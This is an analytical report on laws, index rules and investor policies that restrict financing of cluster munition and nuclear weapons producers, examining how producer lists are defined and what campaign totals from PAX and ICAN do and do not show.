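The most ambitious proposal outside Italy was a Swiss initiative to bar the central bank, foundations and pension funds from financing companies that earn more than 5 percent of their revenue from war material. About 57.5 percent of voters rejected it in November 2020. The result is weak evidence of what Swiss voters think of cluster munitions, because the initiative also covered makers of ordinary rifles and tanks. It would also have missed large companies that make banned weapons as a small part of their business, since arms can easily account for less than 5 percent of their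 revenue.

In Canada, Senator Salma Ataullahjan introduced a simpler bill in December 2016 that would have prohibited owning any stake in, or lending to, a person or company known to have made cluster munitions. Existing investors would have had a year to sell. A Senate committee had yet to examine the bill in February 2018, and the secretariat's later list does not include an investment ban for Canada. Canadian officials had argued that existing law already covers knowing and direct investment in production.

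Few of these laws cover nuclear weapons. Of the eight European countries in the Law Library of Congress's survey, only Switzerland and Liechtenstein prohibit financing them, along with biological and chemical weapons. Both do so without having joined the nuclear ban treaty. But the Swiss financing ban has the same limits as the country's rule on cluster munitions, so a Swiss bank may still make a general loan to an aerospace company that builds nuclear missiles.

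### Are the laws symbolic?

These laws have many exemptions and little visible enforcement, but PAX and the Cluster Munition Coalition argue in *Banning investments in cluster munitions*, a 2019 factsheet for governments, that they create a level playing field. A bank that refuses on its own to lend to a producer loses the interest and fees to a competitor that makes the loan. Under a national ban, the competitor has to refuse too, so the first bank no longer loses business to it. The ban also protects managers from clients or shareholders who complain about lost income.

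This is a good argument for a clear rule, and the Dutch decree comes reasonably close to one for direct loans. The argument is weaker for a law like Italy's, under which one bank refuses to sell a customer a fund that another bank can sell. A national rule also does not bind foreign competitors, so a producer refused by a Dutch bank can still borrow in New York, where the lender has no such rule.

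National rules can still have some influence abroad. Law 220 does not apply to a foreign asset manager without an Italian branch, but Naccarato reports that Italian institutions ask such managers to certify that their funds hold no prohibited companies. A manager who cannot do so loses the sale. The effect on a producer depends on how much money comes from countries with such laws. The factsheet gives no figures to support its claim that bans have "proven to be effective in many states".

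## Who counts as a weapons producer

A bank that refuses to finance producers of banned weapons, whether because of a law or its own policy, needs a list of those companies. Whoever compiles the list has to decide which parts of a weapon count, how much of a company's business they must make up, and whether to list a parent company for what its subsidiaries make. Investors and campaigners have answered these questions differently.

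A hypothetical aircraft manufacturer has revenue of $20 billion a year, with 99.5 percent from civil aircraft and 0.5 percent ($100 million) from a guidance unit for a nuclear missile. The company designed the unit for that missile, which cannot find its target without it. Airbus, best known for its airliners, is one real company like this. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, has excluded Airbus since January 2006 for helping to make two French nuclear missiles, according to ICAN (2026).

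### How PAX built its list

Beenes and Uiterwaal count a company as a producer of cluster munitions if it or a subsidiary develops or produces the weapons, their submunitions or key components. A key component is "an integral and indispensable part" of the weapon. The South Korean company Hanwha qualified by making submunitions for artillery shells, 42,800 of them in 2011 according to the South Korean government. It also sold fuzes, including one for a cluster shell made by another Korean company, Poongsan, and the fuzes alone would probably have qualified it.

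PAX looks back to 30 May 2008, the day negotiators adopted the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A company that has produced the weapons since then stays on the list unless it states publicly that it will end its involvement within 12 months. PAX also counts companies that have only recently started planning or developing a cluster weapon. It accepts as evidence a contract or delivery described in a trade journal or company publication, or a line in a government budget. It also accepts recent advertising, unless better evidence contradicts it.

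These rules put the burden of proof on the company. Poongsan wrote to PAX in 2016 that it had stopped making two types of cluster shell, but it did not mention a third. It displayed that third type at an arms fair in Bahrain the following year, so it stayed on the list. Avibras of Brazil argued that its rockets had a reliable self-destruct device in keeping with the convention. PAX rejected this argument because each rocket carries 70 submunitions and the convention's exemption requires fewer than ten, but it did not know whether Avibras was still making the rockets. Putting the burden on companies is reasonable in such a secretive industry, although the list may include some that have stopped production without announcing it.

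PAX then removed producers without known financiers from this long list, which left a short list of seven companies in 2018. A bank that treats the short list as complete will therefore miss many producers. Israel's IMI Systems, for example, had never been on the short list because the state owned it. When Elbit Systems, a listed company, was about to buy IMI, PAX warned Elbit's investors that they would soon own part of a producer.

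### The key components of a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons are harder to define than cluster munitions because they have many more parts. The oil fund's 2004 ethical guidelines ruled out companies that make weapons which violate fundamental humanitarian principles in normal use. The drafters assumed that only state-owned enterprises made nuclear weapons, so they gave little guidance on private contractors. The Council on Ethics (2018), the independent body that advised the fund on exclusions, recounts that this assumption soon proved wrong. In 2005 the council recommended excluding several companies that tested warheads or built missiles designed solely to carry them.

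The council then had to decide which parts of these weapons would lead to a producer's exclusion. Nuclear weapons consist of hundreds of components, all necessary and designed for this use, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. Excluding every producer of such a component would be far-reaching and very difficult in practice.

In 2017 the council hired an outside expert, who proposed a two-part definition of a key component. It must be "specially designed, developed, produced, or adopted for use in a nuclear weapon system", and it must be essential for the weapon's intended use. The first test excludes a company that makes a standard bolt also used in tractors. The hypothetical guidance unit meets both tests. But if hundreds of components are both necessary and tailored, they also meet both tests, so the definition excludes fewer components than it appears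 to. The council adopted it as a guide and conceded that it did not resolve every problem.

The expert also argued that a submarine whose only purpose is to launch nuclear missiles fits the definition. The council disagreed, pointing out that a missile and its warhead form one physical unit while the submarine is separate, that few other investors excluded submarine builders, and that the preparatory documents called for a high threshold. The physical argument is weak, because a missile that can only be launched from a submarine needs the submarine as much as it needs its own engine. The threshold argument is stronger, because it left a large expansion of the rule to politicians.

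A government commission proposed that expansion in 2020. The Council on Ethics responded in *Consultation NOU 2020* (2020), calling submarines "a difficult demarcation issue" and welcoming the clarification. Since 2021, the guidelines have covered platforms that can only deliver nuclear weapons. In September 2024 the fund excluded General Dynamics of the United States and Larsen & Toubro of India for building such submarines. The commission had also proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to the list, which would raise the same question about the AI in them.

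Norway has not treated products with both nuclear and other uses as grounds for exclusion. PAX and ICAN are stricter in their joint research on nuclear weapons companies. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Methodology* covers technology designed for both military and civilian use, and leaves out only technology that could be used in nuclear warfare but wasn't designed for it. In 2023 the campaign could still give full marks to an investor that had no rule against submarine builders, but its later reports count these builders as producers.

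### Maintenance, joint ventures and parent companies

A company can support a nuclear arsenal without building a weapon. According to ICAN's list of the oil fund's exclusions, the fund excluded BAE Systems in 2018 for maintaining and upgrading American missiles, and Jacobs in 2013 for owning a third of the company that ran Britain's nuclear warhead establishment.

Fluor, Honeywell and Huntington Ingalls are all on the list because of one joint venture in the United States, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. Huntington Ingalls is a naval shipbuilder, but the fund excluded it for its part in producing tritium, at a time when the council did not think that submarines counted. The fund had first excluded Honeywell for work on nuclear testing. That work appears to have ended, but by then the joint venture was another reason to exclude the company.

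Exclusions can also extend to a company that buys an excluded business. In 2007, the fund excluded a maker of missile engines later called Aerojet Rocketdyne. L3Harris bought the company, and the fund excluded L3Harris in May 2024.

Some rules work in the other direction, excluding a subsidiary because of its parent. MSCI, which compiles share indices and sells data used to screen companies, publishes indices that exclude companies tied to controversial weapons. Its rules for cluster munitions exclude any company that is at least half owned by a producer, according to MSCI (2025). They also exclude an industrial company that owns 20 percent or more of a producer, but a financial institution can own up to half.

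As a result, a company that has never handled a weapon can end up on a list. MSCI has linked two Indian technology companies, Mindtree and L&T Technology Services, to cluster munitions, probably because Larsen & Toubro controlled both. Larsen & Toubro makes a launcher that can fire cluster rockets and other types. One argument for listing subsidiaries is that the profits they pay to their parent can finance weapons. But an investor who wants to avoid weapons would not expect the list to include a software company.

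### Why a revenue threshold exempts most producers

Investors often exclude companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from a particular industry. The oil fund's 2016 coal rule, for example, applied to companies that earned at least 30 percent of their income from coal used for power. Even with a 5 percent threshold, the hypothetical aircraft manufacturer could sell up to $1 billion of missile parts a year without being excluded.

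Beenes and Uiterwaal reject any threshold and count every company that makes banned weapons, however small their share of its revenue. Most producers also make other goods, and even 1 percent of a large company's revenue can pay for many weapons. Avibras said in 2010 that it earned $60 million to $70 million a year from cluster munitions. That would be a large share of a small company's revenue, but only about a third of one percent of the aircraft manufacturer's. A 5 percent threshold would probably miss most producers, though the exact number is unknown because they rarely publish such figures.

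A threshold also allows a producer to escape exclusion by merging with a larger company. Suppose a specialist company makes only the guidance unit and earns $100 million a year, which puts it above any threshold. If the aircraft manufacturer buys it, the same factory makes the same part, but the part is now a small enough share of the owner's revenue that investors can finance it again. The oil fund had a similar problem with coal because very large companies could stay below 30 percent, and in 2019 it added limits based on absolute amounts.

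A threshold may still suit an investor who only wants to avoid profiting from weapons. If the aircraft manufacturer paid a fund $1 million in dividends and all its products were equally profitable, about $5,000 would come from the missile. Some savers might accept that. But the threshold puts no pressure on the company to stop making the part.

The main sellers of weapons data seem to agree with PAX on this point. MSCI's index rules set no minimum revenue for controversial weapons, and *Controversial Weapons Research*, which describes ISS STOXX's competing service, calls contract revenue "not relevant" to its assessments.

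### One company under several rules

The table shows how these rules classify the aircraft manufacturer, and what would change if its part went into a cluster rocket instead. "Out" means that the rule excludes the company or classifies it as a producer.

| Rule | Part for a nuclear missile | Part for a cluster rocket |
|---|---|---|
| PAX and ICAN's criteria | Out | Out |
| Oil fund's practice until November 2025 | Out | Out |
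| MSCI's indices without controversial weapons | In | Out |
| Italy's Law 220 | In | Out |
| Dutch decree | In | Out, except for separate civilian projects |
| Threshold of 5 percent of revenue | In | In |

MSCI's indices keep the missile supplier because their list of controversial weapons does not include nuclear weapons. The EU's four categories of prohibited weapons do not include them either. ISS STOXX covers nuclear weapons but lets its clients decide which companies to exclude. It gives each company a red, amber or green signal and a score from 10 to 1, based on how directly the company is involved and how strong the evidence is. It also distinguishes key components from minor ones, and custom-made parts from standard ones. A client might drop only companies with a red signal, or those with an amber signal as well.

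Whether a company is excluded can also depend on where it is based. Bioy and Dutt (2025) report in *Controversial Weapons* that Allianz Global Investors, Danske Bank's asset management arm and the Belgian bank Belfius now accept nuclear weapons companies aligned with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and exclude only those with headquarters outside NATO. The three institutions could buy shares in the aircraft manufacturer if it were French but not if it were Indian.

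Norway may make a similar distinction. In October 2026 a government committee proposed letting the oil fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, the United Kingdom and France, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026). In November 2025 the government had suspended the council's power to recommend exclusions. If the council discovered the aircraft manufacturer today, it would send the fund's managers an unpublished risk assessment, and they would decide whether to talk to the company, vote against its board or sell the shares.

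### How far the lists disagree

| List | Nuclear weapons | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Oil fund, September 2026 | 14 | 2 |
| PAX and ICAN | 25 (2026) | 7 (2018, PAX only) |
| Morningstar Sustainalytics, September 2025 | 110 | 42, including landmines |

The figure of 25 nuclear weapons companies comes from PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, and the figures for Sustainalytics, a data provider owned by Morningstar, come from Bioy and Dutt. The sources disagree less than their counts suggest, because Sustainalytics covers more than 25,000 companies and includes those involved only through ownership, while PAX and ICAN profile heavily involved companies with financiers they can name.

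The company names are better evidence. Bioy and Dutt mention Leonardo of Italy, Thales of France and Moog of the United States as involved in nuclear weapons, but none of them is among the oil fund's 14 exclusions. In 2017 the council recommended excluding Leonardo for corruption, so the fund knows the company well. Leonardo's absence from the nuclear list probably means that the council used different criteria from Bioy and Dutt, although it may have missed something.

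The expert whom the council hired in 2017 also looked at other investors and found that very few of those that excluded nuclear weapons producers clearly defined what counted as one. Few published the names of the companies they excluded. Nobody seems to have published a company-by-company comparison of the main data providers' lists, so the fraction of names they share is unknown.

ETF Stream's *Addressing the lack of consensus on ESG exclusions*, an older trade article, reports that index providers largely agree on excluding controversial weapons, much more than they do on alcohol or fossil fuels. But providers that consider cluster munitions unacceptable can still disagree about whether a company that makes the launcher is a producer.

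An investor cannot avoid the problem by checking only the defence sector, either. ExitArms' *Arms companies that do not belong to the defence sector?* compares six data providers and names 16 arms companies, including Honeywell, that at least some of the providers place in other sectors.

### What a broader definition costs the investor

Firms have to choose between narrow and broad interpretations of Italy's Law 220. In *Interpreting Controversial Weapons* (March 2026), MSCI, which sells the data for both, tested how the choice would have affected returns. Its broad screen covers any exposure to cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines, including aircraft that can deliver them. This screen removes 15 more companies than the narrow one, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Korea Aerospace Industries and Larsen & Toubro.

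MSCI applied both screens to a global index of industrial companies from February 2016 to January 2026. The narrow screen left 2,705 companies and the broad one 2,692. The difference is 13 rather than 15, probably because the test covered only companies that issue shares. On average over the decade, the broad portfolio's cumulative return was 0.85 percentage points lower than the narrow portfolio's, and it was behind 71 percent of the time. The broad portfolio did better from 2017 to 2019, but this narrowed the gap by only about 0.14 percentage points.

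MSCI has a commercial interest in showing that investors can afford its broader screen. A small effect is still plausible, because the two portfolios differ by about one company in 200, and the effect would be even smaller in a fund that also held banks and technology companies. The direction of the effect is less certain to last. Defence shares rose strongly towards the end of the period, so excluding them reduced returns, but they could just as well fall over the next decade.

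For an Italian bank, these returns are a weaker reason to prefer the narrow list than the wish to keep selling popular funds.

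## Counting investors: campaign reports and surveys

PAX and ICAN list producers to find out who finances them. Between October 2009 and December 2018, PAX published nine editions of its report on investors in cluster munition producers. It also publishes Don't Bank on the Bomb, a series on nuclear weapons, with ICAN. Each edition gives the number of financial institutions involved and the amount of money in billions of dollars.

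These totals change when a company joins or leaves the list of producers and when share prices move, as well as when investors buy or sell. The first two causes probably explain the largest changes so far, so a rise or fall in the totals may not show whether the campaigns are succeeding.

### How the researchers count

Profundo, a Dutch research consultancy, does the financial research for both series. It searches company accounts, stock exchange filings, pension funds' published portfolios and commercial databases for institutions that lend to a producer or that underwrite or own its shares or bonds. The April 2026 report by PAX and ICAN covers loans and underwriting since 1 January 2023, and older loans still running on 1 October 2024. For shares and bonds it uses each investor's latest filing, usually from 30 June 2025.

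An institution that only owns shares or bonds appears in the nuclear report if it holds at least 0.5 percent of a company's total. In the cluster munition reports, the minimum was 0.1 percent for Asian companies, which tend to have a few large local shareholders and many small foreign ones, and 1 percent for the rest. These minimums keep the lists readable, but they exclude some large investments while including much smaller ones. A fund with $400 million in a company worth $100 billion owns only 0.4 percent of it, so PAX and ICAN leave the fund out. They include Subhkam Ventures of India for a $2 million stake because the company it invested in, Walchandnagar, is much smaller.

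PAX and ICAN call their totals conservative because many investors are missing. But the totals greatly overstate the money that goes to weapons, because they include all financing for a producer, whatever else it makes. For example, PAX and ICAN count $9.7 billion of shares and bonds in Textron, which had revenue of $14.8 billion in 2025. The nuclear weapons work they describe consists of two contracts for Minuteman missile parts, worth about $69 million together, and a subcontract for the missile's successor, for which they give no value. Their method is suited to identifying everyone with a link to a producer, but not to estimating what investors spend on nuclear weapons.

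The cluster munition reports also add loans, underwriting and holdings into a single total, so they can count the same bond twice. The 2026 nuclear report gives two separate totals, $709 billion for shares and bonds and just under $300 billion for loans and underwriting. Adding them to get a trillion dollars could also count the same bond twice.

Some of the investors are affiliated with the producers. Textron's own pension fund was the sixth-largest investor in the 2017 cluster munition report, with $1.06 billion. In 2018 Beenes and Uiterwaal counted $275 million invested by the Hanwha group, most of it in the group's own weapons maker. Campaigners can hardly expect such investors to sell for ethical reasons.

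### Investors with and without policies

The cluster munition reports sort institutions into three lists. The "Hall of Shame" names those that finance producers. The "Hall of Fame" names those with a published policy that rules out financing any producer and covers all the institution's products and all the producer's activities. "Runners-up" have a policy with exceptions, most often for clients' money, index funds or a producer's civilian projects.

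PAX's *Key Findings* (2017) listed 42 institutions in the Hall of Fame and 46 as runners-up. The 2018 figures were 48 and 62, so the number with some policy rose from 88 to 110 in a year and a half. This is good evidence that written policies were spreading, although PAX looked only for policies published in English or Dutch and invited institutions to send in any it had missed. Some additions may have been older policies that PAX had just discovered. The language limit probably helps explain why 19 of the 42 institutions in the 2017 Hall of Fame were Dutch.

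A policy does not guarantee that an institution has no money in a producer. In 2017, Royal Bank of Canada and the French banking group BPCE were runners-up and also in the Hall of Shame. Norway's oil fund was in the Hall of Fame that year but only a runner-up in 2018, when the researchers found it had $4.4 million invested in producers.

### The cluster munition totals

The table gives the totals since 2011 in billions of dollars, from PAX and, for 2018, from Beenes and Uiterwaal. There was no edition in 2015.

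| Edition | Loans and underwriting | Shares and bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.8 | 30.9 | 39 |
| 2012 | 12.2 | 30.4 | 43 |
| 2013 | 8.4 | 16.0 | 24 |
| 2014 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 27 |
| 2016 | 15.4 | 13.0 | 28 |
| 2017 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 31 |
| 2018 | Not broken down | Not broken down | 8.7 |

The number of institutions changed much less until the last edition. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) reported 166. PAX found 158 in 2016 and 166 again in 2017, but only 88 in 2018.

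The total fell sharply twice, and both times large American companies had just left the list of producers. Lockheed Martin was on the list until 2012 but not in 2013, when the total dropped from $43 billion to $24 billion. Most of that drop was in shares and bonds, as expected when a company with a very large stock market value leaves the list. Other changes to the list may also have contributed.

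The second fall was from $31 billion in 2017 to $8.7 billion in 2018. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2018) presented this as a reduction of more than 70 percent, "due in part" to Textron and Orbital ATK ending production. That understates how much the two companies mattered. PAX's *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* puts their share of the 2017 total at nearly $25 billion, which leaves about $6 billion for the other four producers. The calculation is then simple:

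- Removing Textron and Orbital ATK took about $25 billion off the total.
- The total fell by only about $22 billion.
- Recorded financing for the rest of the list therefore rose by almost $3 billion, from about $6 billion to $8.7 billion.

Part of the $3 billion was in three producers that had just been added to the list: Avibras, Bharat Dynamics and LIG Nex1. Some investors did sell shares in the companies that remained, but on these figures those share sales account for none of the overall fall.

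The number of institutions leads to a similar conclusion. Of the 166 in the 2017 report, 104 were gone a year later, and Beenes and Uiterwaal give the reasons:

| Why the institution left the list | Number |
|---|---|
| It had invested only in Textron or Orbital ATK | 63 |
| Its loans or underwriting were now too old to count | 26 |
| Its shares or bonds fell below the minimum | 15 |

Another 26 institutions joined, which brought the number to 88.

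Only the last group of 15 clearly suggests selling, and those institutions may not have sold everything. When ten institutions fell below the minimum in 2017, PAX found that most had sold some of their shares or bonds but kept the rest. The 26 with old loans may have decided to stop lending, or the producers may not have asked them for more. The researchers had also shortened the period they covered from almost four years to three, so they would have found fewer loans even if the banks had changed nothing.

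Most of the money invested in Textron and Orbital ATK seems to have stayed there. An appendix to the 2018 report names more than 80 institutions that still lent to the two companies, or underwrote or owned their securities. Investors who had kept their shares throughout left the Hall of Shame because the companies had changed, as the campaigners wanted. The totals don't show whether pressure from investors helped bring about the change.

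### Where the remaining investors were

The clearest sign that the campaign influenced investors is the fall in the number from countries that had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In 2011, 38 of the 166 institutions were from those countries. In 2017 there were again 166 institutions, but only 15 were from countries that had joined, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Billions $ invested in producers of globally banned cluster bombs* (2017). That number should have risen, because more countries had joined in the meantime.

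Changes to the list of producers could also explain some of this shift. For example, European investors may have been more likely to own Lockheed Martin than a Chinese rocket manufacturer. But these changes alone seem unlikely to have cut one group by more than half while the other grew. National laws, investors' policies and the stigma created by the treaty probably all contributed, but the figures do not show how much each mattered.

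The number of institutions from countries in the convention fell again in 2018, from 15 to 7, but this fall is less impressive. All eight institutions from France, Germany, Japan and Spain dropped out of the count. Six of them, including Allianz and Mitsubishi UFJ, still had money in Textron or Orbital ATK.

By then, very little of the money that PAX could find came from countries that had joined the convention. The amounts in Beenes and Uiterwaal's table add up to about $5.1 billion from Chinese institutions and $2.8 billion from South Korean ones, together nine tenths of the total. The seven institutions from countries in the convention had invested $27.5 million, about 0.3 percent, so selling all of it would have had little effect on the producers.

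The December 2018 edition appears to be the last. The Stop Explosive Investments page on producers still gives the seven companies and the $9 billion from that year. No comparable figure therefore exists for the period since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### The nuclear weapons totals

The nuclear series has continued. PAX and ICAN compare their latest figures with those of the three previous editions, again in billions of dollars:

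| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 454.4 | 470.9 | 508.1 | 697.4 |
| Bonds | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| **Shares and bonds** | **461.2** | **476.8** | **513.6** | **709.2** |
| Loans | 180.2 | 221.6 | 205.3 | 207.6 |
| Underwriting | 105.3 | 54.5 | 64.6 | 92.1 |
| **Loans and underwriting** | **285.5** | **276.2** | **270.0** | **299.7** |

The column for 2025 contains the figures published in April 2026, which cover 301 institutions, up from 260 in the previous edition. PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026* (2026), a web page about the report, gives the earlier number as 206, probably because someone swapped two digits. The report itself and its PAX and ICAN launch page both give 260. Using 206 would make the increase 46 percent instead of 16 percent.

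American institutions make up 187 of the 301 on the list and own 87 percent of the recorded shares and bonds. Four of them, Vanguard, BlackRock, Capital Group and State Street, own more than half of the total, much of it on behalf of clients. European institutions own about $56 billion, or 8 percent.

Only three of the 301 institutions come from a country that has joined the nuclear ban treaty. All three are South African, with $185 million between them. This is weak evidence of the treaty's influence, because few countries with large financial sectors have joined it. Ireland has joined, and no Irish institution is on the list, but PAX and ICAN assign each investment to the parent company's country, so a fund that an American manager runs from Dublin counts as American.

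### How share prices inflate the totals

Shares account for $189 billion of the $196 billion increase in holdings between the last two editions. A rise in share prices increases the value of a holding even if the investor buys nothing.

An investor's holdings can grow in the totals even when it sells shares, because the share price may have risen. According to PAX and ICAN, BAE Systems' share price rose by 101 percent between 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and March 2024. Leaving exchange rates aside, a pension fund with $100 million of the shares on the first date would have had $201 million by the second. If it had then sold a quarter of its shares, it would still have had about $151 million, and the totals would show its investment up by half.

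The same applies to the list as a whole. The recorded value of shares rose 37 percent, from $508 billion to $697 billion. If prices had risen by 20 percent on average and nobody had traded, the value would have grown by $102 billion, more than half of the actual increase. An average rise of 20 percent is plausible because defence shares rose strongly in 2025, but it is only an illustration, since companies such as Boeing and Honeywell also have large civilian businesses that affect their share prices.

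There is also a more general reason to think that share prices explain much of the increase. If PAX and ICAN could list every owner, the total would equal the companies' stock market value, and trading between investors would not change it. In practice, the reported total can also rise when a company issues new shares, when a company joins the list, or when shares pass from investors too small to count to larger ones.

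Between the last two editions, Amentum replaced Jacobs on the list and BWX Technologies was added. The comparison does not separate these companies' contribution from price changes.

This also makes the total a poor measure of divestment. If a Danish pension fund sells $600 million of shares to Vanguard, the total stays the same. If it sells them to thousands of small investors, the total falls by $600 million, but the company is no worse off than in the first case.

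The figures can be more informative for individual investors. The figure for The Children's Investment Fund, a British hedge fund, rose from $4.3 billion to $16.3 billion between editions. Share prices alone are unlikely to explain a rise of that size, so the fund probably bought shares, or its stake in another company passed the minimum. The figure for Ascensus, an American retirement services company, barely changed, from $13.6 billion to $13.7 billion. Either the shares it held did not rise much or it sold some of them.

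The number of institutions is less sensitive to prices than the dollar total. When a share price doubles, an investor with 0.4 percent of the company still has 0.4 percent and stays off the list. Something other than share prices must therefore explain the rise from 260 to 301 institutions, possibly new lenders and shareholders or the two new companies on the list.

Loans and underwriting are the best place to look for an effect on producers, because they bring in new money for the company. Loans were almost unchanged between the last two editions, while underwriting rose by $27 billion. Producers did not necessarily have more to spend, since companies often issue bonds to repay old debts. But the totals were slightly higher in 2025 than in 2022, and one would expect them to have fallen if many banks had been refusing to deal with these companies and others had not replaced them.

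### Looser policies since 2022

In 2023 PAX and ICAN published a separate report on 109 exclusions of nuclear weapons producers. Since then, several European institutions have relaxed their rules. Governments and arms companies have pressed investors to support the defence industry, and many of the investors cite the war in Ukraine or wider international tensions.

The most significant changes are at institutions that used to exclude nuclear weapons completely. The Danish pension fund PFA loosened its exclusion in May 2025, saying that this would let it invest in more defence companies, including Airbus, Thales, BAE Systems and Boeing. The Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar also relaxed its exclusion, according to a February 2026 press report. PAX had recognised both institutions in 2018 for avoiding cluster munitions, listing PFA in its Hall of Fame and Länsförsäkringar as a runner-up.

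Other institutions have also loosened their rules:

- **Danske Bank**, the largest bank in Denmark, widened the range of nuclear weapons producers it could invest in. The Copenhagen Post reported the change in October 2024.
- **Allianz**, the German insurer and asset manager, announced in March 2025 that its funds marketed as sustainable could invest in these companies too.
- **SEB**, a Swedish bank, updated its policy in June 2025 to allow business with nuclear weapons companies that have their headquarters in NATO countries.
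- **Belfius and KBC**, two Belgian banks, had also loosened their restrictions by August 2025, according to the newspaper De Morgen.

Investors are changing their rules on nuclear weapons partly because they want to invest in ordinary defence companies. Many large European arms companies make both ordinary defence equipment and nuclear weapons. A strict nuclear exclusion prevents a fund that wants to support Europe's defence from investing in Airbus, BAE Systems or Thales. The fund can keep the exclusion and invest only in smaller or more specialised companies, or it can relax the exclusion, as PFA did. Cluster munitions pose less of a problem, because fewer of these companies make them.

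These examples show that some institutions have loosened their policies, but not how many. PAX and ICAN collected announcements of looser policies, and institutions that keep their old rules have nothing to announce. They write that many institutions have kept their exclusions, but don't give a number. In July 2025, 12 European financial institutions even called on the EU to widen its definition of controversial weapons.

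The policy changes also explain little of the increase in the totals. PFA, Länsförsäkringar, Belfius and KBC are not among the 301 institutions. PFA announced its change only weeks before the end of June 2025 and may not have bought anything by then, and Länsförsäkringar's change came later still. Even if they do buy, they may never own 0.5 percent of a company as large as Airbus. A medium-sized pension fund can adopt or abandon an exclusion without affecting PAX and ICAN's figures.

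SEB does appear, with $930 million in loans and underwriting, but the figure covers deals since January 2023, so some or all of them may predate the new policy.

### Do the counts measure success?

The reports are useful even if their totals are imprecise, because they identify which institutions have money in a producer. A saver can look up a bank, a journalist can ask it for an explanation, and other banks can see that competitors manage without this business. The lists of policies show what institutions have promised, and comparing them with the lists of investors can reveal broken promises or loopholes.

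Neither the totals nor the number of policies shows whether anyone made fewer weapons. Exclusion policies would have no effect on a producer that never needed those investors. PAX came close to admitting this in 2017, when 88 institutions had policies against financing the producers and it wrote that producers "still have no problem financing their activities".

PAX replies that the companies' own behaviour shows divestment works. According to PAX's *New report shows divestment from cluster bombs works*, five companies had said since 2009 that they would stop producing cluster munitions. Orbital ATK later published a report that mentioned pressure from the financial sector, especially in Europe.

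This is better evidence than any of the totals because it concerns production and includes a producer's reason for stopping. It does not show that financial pressure was decisive, since companies can have several reasons to stop and may choose to mention only some of them. It also does not fit well with the campaign's slogan that without money there can be no production. If producers had no trouble raising money in 2017, investors probably influenced them by damaging their reputation or making them worry about future financing, rather than by cutting off their funds.

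## Weapons exclusions in stock indices and EU rules

PAX and ICAN count an index fund like any other investor, but its manager buys whatever is in the index. The company that compiles the index can make many funds sell their holdings in a weapons maker at once by removing it from the index. EU rules also influence what indices include, because an index or fund must exclude certain weapons makers to carry some labels.

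### How an index drops a company

If funds worth $50 billion track an index in which a rocket manufacturer makes up 0.02 percent of the total, together they own $10 million of its shares. If the index provider then removes the manufacturer for making cluster rockets, the funds sell those shares to keep their returns in line with the index, as they have promised, whatever their managers think of cluster munitions. The ethical decisions are the provider's choice of which weapons to exclude and the investor's choice of this index over an ordinary one.

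MSCI builds its ex Controversial Weapons indices by removing companies from its standard indices. The standard indices do not change, so a fund that tracks one of them keeps the rocket manufacturer.

MSCI makes these removals only at quarterly reviews, at the end of February, May, August and November. It generally announces them nine business days ahead and uses research from the end of the previous month. If its researchers identified the rocket manufacturer on 5 May, they would miss the cut-off for the May review, and the funds would keep the shares until the end of August. MSCI does not add industrial or materials companies to the index if it has not yet researched them.

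### Which weapons the indices exclude

MSCI's ex Controversial Weapons indices cover cluster bombs, landmines, chemical and biological weapons, depleted uranium, blinding lasers, white phosphorus and weapons with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. To be listed, a weapon must be widely banned or restricted by treaties, or national laws must prohibit investing in it. No treaty bans depleted uranium, but MSCI includes it because investors asked for it, and cites Belgium's law against investing in it. That law has therefore helped shape funds sold in other countries.

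Nuclear weapons seem to meet the same criteria, since Switzerland and Liechtenstein restrict their financing. MSCI leaves them off this list, which it describes as reflecting the views of the institutional investors it consulted. It sells other indices to investors who disagree. Its ex Select Controversies indices also exclude nuclear weapons and civilian firearms. So do its ESG Screened indices, according to Goh, in *MSCI launches ESG-screened indices for professional investors*. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.)

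The amount of money tracking these indices is hard to estimate. MSCI's methodology gives no figure. When the ex Controversial Weapons indices launched, A-Team Insight reported that BlackRock would base a series of funds on them, but did not report how large the funds would be. An MSCI fact sheet gives $88.58 trillion for the World ex Controversial Weapons index, but this is the stock market value of its 1,277 companies, not the money in funds that track it.

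Given the index's market value, if $500 billion tracked it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the funds would own about 0.6 percent of each company in it. They would need about $4.4 trillion to own 5 percent. Excluding a producer from this one index therefore probably forces the sale of only a small part of its shares, unless many ordinary funds also switch to indices that exclude weapons.

### What the EU requires

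Three sets of EU rules deal with weapons in investment funds and indices. One requires only disclosure, while the other two require exclusion, but only from products that use a particular label or name.

The disclosure rule comes from the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which has applied since 2021. Its "principal adverse impact" indicators measure the harm that investments may do. Indicator 14 is the share of investments in companies that make or sell controversial weapons. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) explains that this indicator covers only anti-personnel mines and cluster, chemical and biological weapons. A €100 million fund with €200,000 in the rocket manufacturer would report 0.2 percent and could keep the shares.

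Indicator 14 can still discourage investment. Funds with a sustainable objective, which disclose under Article 9 of the SFDR, must take the indicator into account when showing that their investments do no significant harm. *ESG, SFDR, and Defence Investment*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes how this left managers doubting whether any defence company could qualify, even one that made none of the four weapons.

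The EU's climate benchmark rules go further by requiring any index labelled "Paris-aligned" or "Climate Transition" to exclude, among other things, companies involved in "any activities" related to the listed weapons. Index providers don't have to offer a labelled index, but those that do cannot include a producer in it, however small its weapons business.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, extended this exclusion to many more funds in its 2024 guidelines on fund names. A fund that calls itself "ESG", "sustainable", "green" or "impact" must put at least 80 percent of its money into investments that match the name. It must also exclude the same weapons companies as the climate benchmarks. A manager who wants to keep the shares can remove the word from the fund's name.

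| Rule | Whom it affects | What it requires |
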